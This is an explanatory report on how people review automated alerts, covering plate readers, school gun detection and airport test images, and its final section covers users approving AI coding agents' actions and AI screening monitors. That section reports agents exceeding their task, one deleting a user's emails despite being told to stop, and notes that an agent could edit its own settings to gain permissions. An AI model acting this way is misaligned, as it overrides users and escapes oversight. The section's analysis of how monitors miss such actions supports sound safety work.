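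Police can prepare their response while they wait for a hit to be confirmed. When a fixed camera produces a hit, desk staff at the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department check the car's status and, while they wait, alert patrol units, request a helicopter and coordinate the response. Deputies who start following a car before confirmation must tell dispatch that they are doing so because of a plate-reader hit. Officers planning a high-risk stop usually have to wait for backup anyway, so confirming the hit by phone with the other agency may add little delay. But everyone who arrives may take the helicopter and the other cars as a sign that somebody has already confirmed the hit. The dispatcher should therefore announce that it is unconfirmed and be able to call off the stop.

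Many rules can be satisfied without a full check. The Virginia State Police policy says that an alert is not reasonable suspicion, but it lets an officer act after comparing the alert with the hot-list notification, and only encourages verification by radio. Truckee Police Department's draft says that officers should verify an alert with the state database "if practicable", and soon afterwards that they will do so before taking any enforcement action. An officer who skipped the query could cite the "if practicable" wording.

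### When waiting is dangerous

In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. According to Matthews, a student injured in the attack alleges in a lawsuit that Omnilert was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. If so, there was no alert for a reviewer to delay before the shooting. The case is a reason not to respond to Kenwood simply by raising the alert threshold, because a stricter setting would probably miss more real guns.

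When the software detects a real gun, a two-minute delay for review could lead to deaths. But if armed police had responded to every alert that Baltimore County's schools received, more than 99% of the responses would have been unnecessary. While an alert is being reviewed, a school can take steps that threaten nobody, such as locking doors or having someone watch the live camera. Police could also start driving towards the school, provided they know that the alert is unverified and that they may have to turn back.

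Waiting can also be dangerous on the road, such as when a kidnapped child may be in the car. Truckee Police Department's draft waives the status check in "exigent circumstances" but still requires officers to read the plate. This is sensible, since stopping the wrong car doesn't help the child. The exception should require evidence of immediate danger in addition to a database entry for a serious crime. Otherwise it would cover every outdated homicide entry, and mistakes on those are the most likely to lead officers to draw their guns.

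For an ordinary stolen car, the main risk of waiting for confirmation is that the car gets away. Suppose officers have correctly read 100 listed plates, 20 of the entries are outdated, and 5% of cars disappear while officers wait. Waiting spares 20 innocent drivers a stop and loses four of the 80 stolen cars, though those four stay on the list and may turn up again. If half the cars disappeared, officers would lose 40 stolen cars, and an ordinary stop without confirmation would be easier to defend.

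Following a car has risks too, because the driver may notice and flee. Los Angeles plate alerts led to nine pursuits in two months, and one ended with a damaged car and a chase on foot. The inspector general did not report whether any of these drivers fled while officers waited for confirmation, so the pursuits don't show how much danger waiting adds.

Little evidence exists on how effective graded rules are in practice. Roseville, which requires confirmation before a stop, reports no stops caused by misreads, but that is the department's own count. The Truckee draft requires a yearly audit of at least ten searches of stored plate data, to check that staff had a documented reason for each. That audit would not show whether officers read the plate before stopping a car.

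## How can an organisation tell whether its checks are real?

A dispatcher who clicks "confirm" without looking can leave the same record as one who compares every plate with its picture: a name, a time and an approval. A signature shows who took responsibility for a decision but not how they reached it. In the Mayfield case, three FBI examiners approved the match to the wrong man.

Training records have a similar weakness. Los Angeles police staff must complete a two-hour online course and pass a quiz before they can search plate-reader data, but never have to repeat the course, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General. A pass shows that someone knew the rules on the day of the quiz. The department also inspects its staff's search terms each month. These inspections might expose an officer who looks up a former partner's car, but not one who confirms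 alerts without reading the plate.

To be useful, a measure has to come out differently when reviewers stop looking.

### Time, rejections and agreement

Software can log how long each decision takes. If a full plate check needs two and a half minutes, an approval after four seconds can't have included a database query. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real check, because the reviewer may have been answering the radio. If there is a minimum time, reviewers can also wait it out without doing anything useful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

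Proof that someone looked at the evidence doesn't show that they noticed what was wrong. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched screens of 24 letters for a rare T or O. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets. The published figures imply that their eyes had landed on the target in more than 40% of those misses.

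An organisation learns more by logging the steps of the check, such as enlarging the picture or querying the database. An auditor can then count the approvals given without first querying the database, but still can't tell from the log whether the reviewer read the result.

A rejection or approval rate means little unless the organisation knows what share of its alerts are false. Even a rejection rate that matches that share can result from careless reviewing. In Roseville, where 71% of alerts were misreads, a reviewer who rejected 71% of alerts at random would have accepted about 21 of every 71 false alerts and rejected about 21 of every 29 correct ones.

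Another option is to give the same alerts to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. Raw agreement can look impressive for no good reason. If both approve 95% of alerts at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If these two reviewers agreed on 92% of alerts, kappa would be only about 0.16.

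High agreement between two reviewers, as measured by kappa, doesn't establish that they are right, since two reviewers who both skip the database query will agree about every outdated record. Disagreement is more revealing because at least one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of alerts, their average error rate is at least 5%.

Tracing what happened after each alert comes closest to measuring whether the reviewer was right. But outcomes are recorded mainly for alerts that somebody acted on, and staff in the New Zealand supermarket trial often failed to record even those. A correct alert that a reviewer rejected usually has no recorded outcome. An auditor can partly fill this gap by rechecking a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts without seeing the reviewers' answers. The auditor needs better sources than the reviewers had, such as a call to the agency that entered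 the record, and has to check before the record changes.

### Fictitious threats in airport X-rays

An organisation can also insert alerts to which it already knows the answer. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the security officer flags it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fictitious. The system also records misses, and an officer's hit rate is the share of fictitious threats they detect.

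At many airports under EU rules, officers whose hit rate on these tests falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they can screen again (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The hit rate measures only the share of threats that officers catch, so an officer who flagged every bag would score 100%. An airport therefore also needs to know how often its officers flag harmless bags.

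The projected images don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 working screeners rate 600 images from one European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, such as the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible places, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

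Unrealistic threats should generally be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats the officers would find. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Reviewers of plate and face alerts could get more realistic tests than airport screeners do. A control room can save past false alerts and show them again with new times and locations, without editing the pictures. Airports can reuse complete bag images only where the screener can't see the real bag. A dispatcher can't see the real car either, but a patrol officer who gets a test alert can see through the windscreen that the car isn't there.

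The control room should test reviewers with correct alerts as well as false ones. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Using both kinds also lets the control room calculate a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion, as well as the false approval rate.

### What 40 tests can measure

Suppose a reviewer accepts 2 of 40 seeded false alerts. The estimated false approval rate is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a share is:

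standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of tests)

This gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The sample is too small to simply add and subtract two standard errors, because the resulting range, −2% to 12%, includes negative rates, which are impossible. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%, so this reviewer might accept anywhere from about 3 to 33 of 200 false alerts in real work.

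| Seeded false alerts | Accepted | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| 40 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 3% to 8% |

Forty tests are enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but too few to rank reasonably careful reviewers. If one reviewer wrongly accepts 2 of 40 and another wrongly accepts 6, two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance, so a manager who disciplines the second may be punishing bad luck. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate of the team's performance, but it can hide one person who never looks at the alerts.

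For these intervals to be valid, the tests must also resemble real false alerts. A thousand easy tests would give a precise estimate of how well reviewers handle easy alerts, but wouldn't show how well they handle harder ones.

### How tests change the reviewer

Tests can improve a reviewer's performance as well as measure it. Wolfe and colleagues had people search X-ray images for guns and knives that seldom appeared, without telling them whether they were right. In the middle of the task, the researchers inserted a burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback after every answer. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven changes they tried that helped people find more of the rare targets. It also increased false alarms.

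The burst had led people to report weapons on less evidence, and they continued to do so when weapons became rare again. Caruso and colleagues explain that people had estimated how common weapons were from the burst, the only part with feedback.

For alert reviewers, the kind of test alert to add depends on which kind is rare. The reviewer in the earlier example gets 990 correct alerts and 10 false ones and, using the best criterion, accepts 7 of the false ones. If tests make false alerts seem to be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, and the reviewer adjusts fully, that number falls to 3 or 4, but the number of correct alerts rejected rises from 1 to about 16. That tradeoff is worthwhile if each false approval may put an innocent driver at gunpoint. Where most alerts are already false, adding more false ones would encourage reviewers to dismiss correct ones, so the tests should mostly be correct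 alerts.

Becker and colleagues found that scattering the tests singly through the task helped students find more of the ordinary targets, about as much as a burst of tests did. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a target in one display out of ten, and added 50 tests with feedback. False alarms did not increase, unlike in Wolfe's experiment, but they were so rare that the researchers couldn't calculate d′ or the criterion.

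In another of their experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When every test contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Finding letters on a screen is very different from police work, but the result is a good reason to vary the tests. A control room that seeds only misread plates shouldn't expect its reviewers to catch more outdated records.

Even tests without feedback improved detection of the letter that appeared in most of them. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, especially after a missed test, because people who don't notice the target can't learn from it. But Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

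There is less evidence from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that did not, but much of the performance data is secret. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Tests are therefore better established as a way to measure reviewers than as a substitute for a second reviewer.

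### When a test causes trouble

Reviewers who learn to recognise tests can pass them and still rubber-stamp everything else. A test made from an old photograph may show summer trees in January, or the tests may always arrive at ten past the hour. Reviewers have a strong reason to look for such clues if a low score threatens their jobs. The organisation can ask reviewers to mark any alert they think is a test, then see whether they guess better than chance. It has to do this sparingly, or reviewers will start looking for tests instead of errors.

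Tests also take time from real alerts. The reviewer in the earlier example gets 20 plate alerts an hour and needs two and a half minutes for each. Adding one test an hour raises the average wait before a check begins from about 6 minutes to about 9, and adding two raises it to about 14. At one test an hour, it takes a full working week to run 40 tests and ten weeks to run 400. The software could hold tests back until the queue is empty, but then they would measure only how reviewers behave when they have plenty of time.

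In a control room with few alerts, tests either produce results slowly or make up a large share of what reviewers see. Roseville averaged two alerts a day. One test a week would take most of a year to produce 40 results there, but with one test a day, a third of the alerts its reviewers saw would be fake.

The worst outcome of a test alert is that it sends armed officers to a real person. At an airport, the screen shows that a threat was fictitious as soon as the officer flags it. Alert software can do the same by intercepting the reviewer's approval before it reaches anyone else, but this works only if other people can't learn of the alert another way. The Kenwood High School alert went to 15 people at once, and a test sent the same way could have brought police to the school just as the real alert did. A reviewer might also radio a hit to patrol cars before clicking anything. Tests are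 therefore safest at a desk that receives alerts before anyone else, and dispatchers need a way to check whether an alert is a test.

Checks of database records are especially hard to test. A realistic test would need a fake outdated entry, and if that entry went into a shared database, any other department's camera could match it to a real car. The control room would need a separate practice database that returns results only for test alerts. Without one, the control room can test how well its reviewers read plates but needs audits to find out whether they catch outdated records.

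### The Los Angeles form

When a Los Angeles patrol car's in-car camera produces an alert, the software lets officers choose one outcome from a list that includes "arrest – felony", "not stolen" and "vehicle recovered/towed/impounded". If they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken". The separate system for roof-mounted cameras doesn't record outcomes.

The table applies these rules to some possible events.

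| What happened | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Officers were busy and ignored the alert | "No action taken" |
| Officers made a stop but forgot to fill in the form | "No action taken" |
| Officers queried the database, found that the car was no longer wanted and drove on | "Not stolen" or "no action taken" |
| Officers held the driver at gunpoint, then learned that the car was no longer wanted | "Not stolen" |
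| Officers recovered a stolen car and arrested the driver | The arrest or the recovery, but not both |
| The alert came only from a roof-mounted camera | No outcome |

A successful check and a stop at gunpoint can therefore leave the same entry. For 4,575 of the 5,911 plates (77%) in the two-month review, officers had confirmed the plate and the record showed "no action taken". The form doesn't show how many of those officers had made a decision and how many had just left it blank.

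The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General had to watch body-camera video and read reports to find out what had happened in the stops that led to arrests. Its counts of plates with no action, inaccurate entries and vehicles that turned out not to be stolen add up to 5,918, seven more than the number of plates, so the categories must overlap or mix plates with alerts.

The inspector general recommended a standard way to document stops that begin with an alert. The most useful change would be to record the check and the stop separately, including when officers queried the database and whether they drew their guns. A blank answer should appear as "not recorded" rather than "no action taken", which is a claim about what officers did.

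### Oak Park's monthly reports

Oak Park, a village next to Chicago, had only eight plate-reader cameras but kept much more revealing records of its stops. Its police reported to a citizens' oversight committee every stop that followed an alert. Police chief Johnson (2025), in *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)*, describes this as a monthly audit that also covers approved searches of the camera data.

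Barnhart (2024), who chaired the committee, added up the results for it in *May 2024 Flock Analysis*. From August 2022 to April 2024, the cameras scanned over five million plates and police made 37 stops. Of these, 32 were for cars reported stolen, and 15 of the 32 were mistakes caused by inaccurate records in LEADS, the state police database. That is 47% of the stolen-car stops and 41% of all stops. With only 37 stops, the underlying rate for all stops could plausibly be from about a quarter to nearly three-fifths, but even a quarter would be a serious problem.

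The reports also show that everyone in the cars police stopped by mistake was black, except in one case where police did not report the person's race. Waiting for complaints would have revealed none of this, because the committee had received no specific complaints about the 15 stops. Barnhart points out that most of the drivers lived elsewhere and probably didn't know how to complain.

His memo argues for cancelling the camera contract, so it isn't neutral, but the count comes from what the police reported. He concludes that removing the cameras was the only appropriate remedy, since Oak Park could do little about records that other departments failed to update. That seems too pessimistic, because before making the stop, officers could have asked the agency that entered the record to check its files. For the eight cars reported stolen in Oak Park, those files were in the officers' own department.

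Johnson wrote a year later that the committee had found no misuse of the technology by staff. This is consistent with the 15 mistakes, because officers who stop an innocent driver over an outdated record have not misused the cameras. An audit that looks only for misuse would miss such mistakes.

Even these reports can't show how well Oak Park's reviewers did overall. The Oak Park Police Department's *2024 Annual Report* lists 29,124 alerts, about 80 a day, of which 27,194 were for stolen plates. Police stopped very few of these cars and reported no stops from January to April. The committee did not learn how many of the other alerts were false, or whether anyone had examined them. The 15 mistaken stops show that reviewers approved some false alerts, but nobody can calculate a false approval rate without knowing how many false alerts they rejected.

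The Village of Oak Park ended its contract for the cameras on 5 August 2025, according to its web page *Automated License Plate Readers* (2022, updated 6 August 2025).

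## Does the same decline happen when people approve the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before some of these steps. In the largest experiment on such requests, people approved 86% of the dangerous ones and did worse as the number of requests grew.

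### How a permission prompt differs from a database hit

A permission prompt resembles an alert because a person can say yes or no before anything happens. Approving an action that the user never wanted, or one that destroys something valuable, is equivalent to accepting a false alert.

But unlike a plate alert, which is about somebody else's car, a permission prompt interrupts the reviewer's own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing what might go wrong. Each rejection delays a task the user wants finished.

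Unlike a dispatcher, the user has the advantage of knowing what the task was. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task.

That knowledge helps little if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. To check it, the user would have to open the script and follow the code, which takes longer than the few seconds a dispatcher needs to read a plate. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

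Organisations can also have monitoring software flag an agent's behaviour for someone other than the user to review. That reviewer isn't waiting for the task to finish, but may not know what the user wanted. The experiments described here tested people in the user's position, so they are weaker evidence about how these reviewers behave.

### What users approve

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most data on approval habits. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

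These rates alone don't show that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the contrast with permission prompts is hard to interpret.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

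Experienced users check fewer individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, that share rose to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have replaced step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in. This can work well for edits that are easy to undo, but it is too slow for a command that deletes a database in a second.

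Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents did this, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for agent use.

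### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

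Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may account for part of the drop. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and the company published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own software. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that testers could have caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects and still missed most of them.

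The experiment doesn't show how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so it's hard to tell whether they had stopped reading or become more lenient. If they approved 97% of harmless requests throughout, like ordinary users, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 early in a session to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, meaning they were approving dangerous requests almost as readily as harmless ones. But if they were approving 99% of harmless requests by that point, d′ was still about 0.7, and greater leniency explains more of the change.

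Research on pilots and hospital alerts had given reason to expect this decline, and this experiment measured it on permission prompts. The explanation for the decline still rests largely on analogy. Dangerous requests were rare, as in studies of the prevalence effect, and the testers had other work to do, as in studies of complacency, but nobody varied either condition to see whether it contributed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer tires as requests increase, but it uses a simulated reviewer and calls for a study with real people.

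### Reviewing the code afterwards

Developers can also let the agent work, then check the result themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

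Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had tried to check the code, but often in ways that could not have exposed the problem. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 of the 71 cases, and in five of those they misread it.

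A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents, which made no detectable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%.

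At work, the amount of code is a further problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| For every 100 earlier pull requests | Before | After |
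|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | about 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | about 99 |

The table combines the study's rounded figures. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not simply stopped working, but about nine times as many changes went without any human review. Over the same period, the share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

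The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the share of undone changes would not reflect defects nobody had noticed yet. The study also can't separate reviewer fatigue from a deliberate decision to let software approve some changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) says that researchers still need controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias among people reviewing AI-written pull requests.

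AI-written reviews may not help people find serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers who received such reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

### Fewer prompts

The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that people would check better if agents asked for approval less often. But even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts can't be enough if the remaining ones look the same.

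Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this more directly with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through, and people were asked to approve only the other ten, which included all seven that overreached.

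The second group saw far fewer prompts, and 70% of them were for overreach, compared with 39% in the first group. But the second group approved 46% of the overreach and the first group 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group could set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid each category of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about.

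Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since the overreach included things people may have wanted, such as a phone call to confirm a flight and $12 of travel insurance. The experiment was also a simulation, so nobody could lose money or data. It is still a good reason not to assume that people will use the time saved to examine the remaining requests more carefully.

The choice of which actions still need a prompt also matters. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents may freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting a job. One reason for these limits is that an agent could otherwise edit its own settings and give itself more permissions.

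The prompt should also show what will change. "Delete 2,140 customer records, no backup found" gives the user something to judge, whereas a line of code may not. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes approved sensitive actions without close review less often. Careful people may do both, so this doesn't prove that a better display would make others more careful.

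### Restricted environments

A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, and unlike an approval prompt, it works even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent works on a copy of the code and has no access to customer data, most prompts become unnecessary because a mistake would do little harm.

Telling an agent to be careful is not enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its backups. Keeping the backups where the agent could not reach them would have been safer than adding a warning to its instructions.

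Sandboxes have drawbacks. Anthropic says someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need access to a network or the host computer break the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. A gap in the sandbox may be especially dangerous because people relax when they are using one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment.

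There is little data on how many incidents sandboxes prevent. But the case for them depends less on how people behave, because a command can't delete files it has no access to.

### A second model that screens requests

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model approves or blocks many of the agent's actions. A fast check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one then reasons about them. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

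Anthropic found that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Whether the screen blocks an action or only passes it to a person makes a large difference:

dangerous actions carried out = those the screen misses + (those it flags × false approval rate)

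The table applies this to 100 dangerous requests, using the 17% miss rate and treating overreach in Yan's experiment as dangerous. It assumes Anthropic's testers would be no more careful with flagged requests.

| Who decides | Carried out, people like Yan's participants | Carried out, people like Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|
| A person sees every request | 40 | 86 |
| A person sees only the 83 flagged requests | 55 | 89 |
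| The screen blocks all 83 flagged requests | 17 | 17 |

Showing people only the doubtful requests saves them time, but it makes the outcome worse unless they become strict enough to offset what the screen misses. In this example, people like Yan's participants would have to reduce their false approval rate from 40% to below 28%. Blocking by default protects people better, although it also stops some actions they wanted.

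The screening model may make the same mistakes as the agent. If a user says "clean up old branches", an agent may delete shared versions of the code when the user meant only the copies on their own computer. A screening model with similar training may misinterpret the instruction in the same way and approve the deletion. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Hiding the agent's explanations from the screening model doesn't solve this, because both models still interpret the same request.

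Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. It missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it didn't check edits to files inside the project. Of the ones it did check, it still missed 70%. These requests were much harder than normal work, and Anthropic has since changed the screen. The test doesn't show whether a model from another company would have made the same mistakes.

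People may also miss the dangerous commands that the screen misses. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a newer version of the screen blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the other 116, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those the screen caught. If human and machine errors had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Requiring both the screen and a tester to approve each command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

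The screen also makes the job harder for whoever reviews the requests it lets through. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A screen with the early version's error rates would leave 17 dangerous requests among about 9,900, so the share would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 580. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them.

For many users, software has already replaced most of this review. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference is only moderate evidence that auto mode is safer. The software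 developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An organisation that relies on such reviewers could test them the same way as the paid testers, by occasionally replacing the text of a harmless request with that of a dangerous one.
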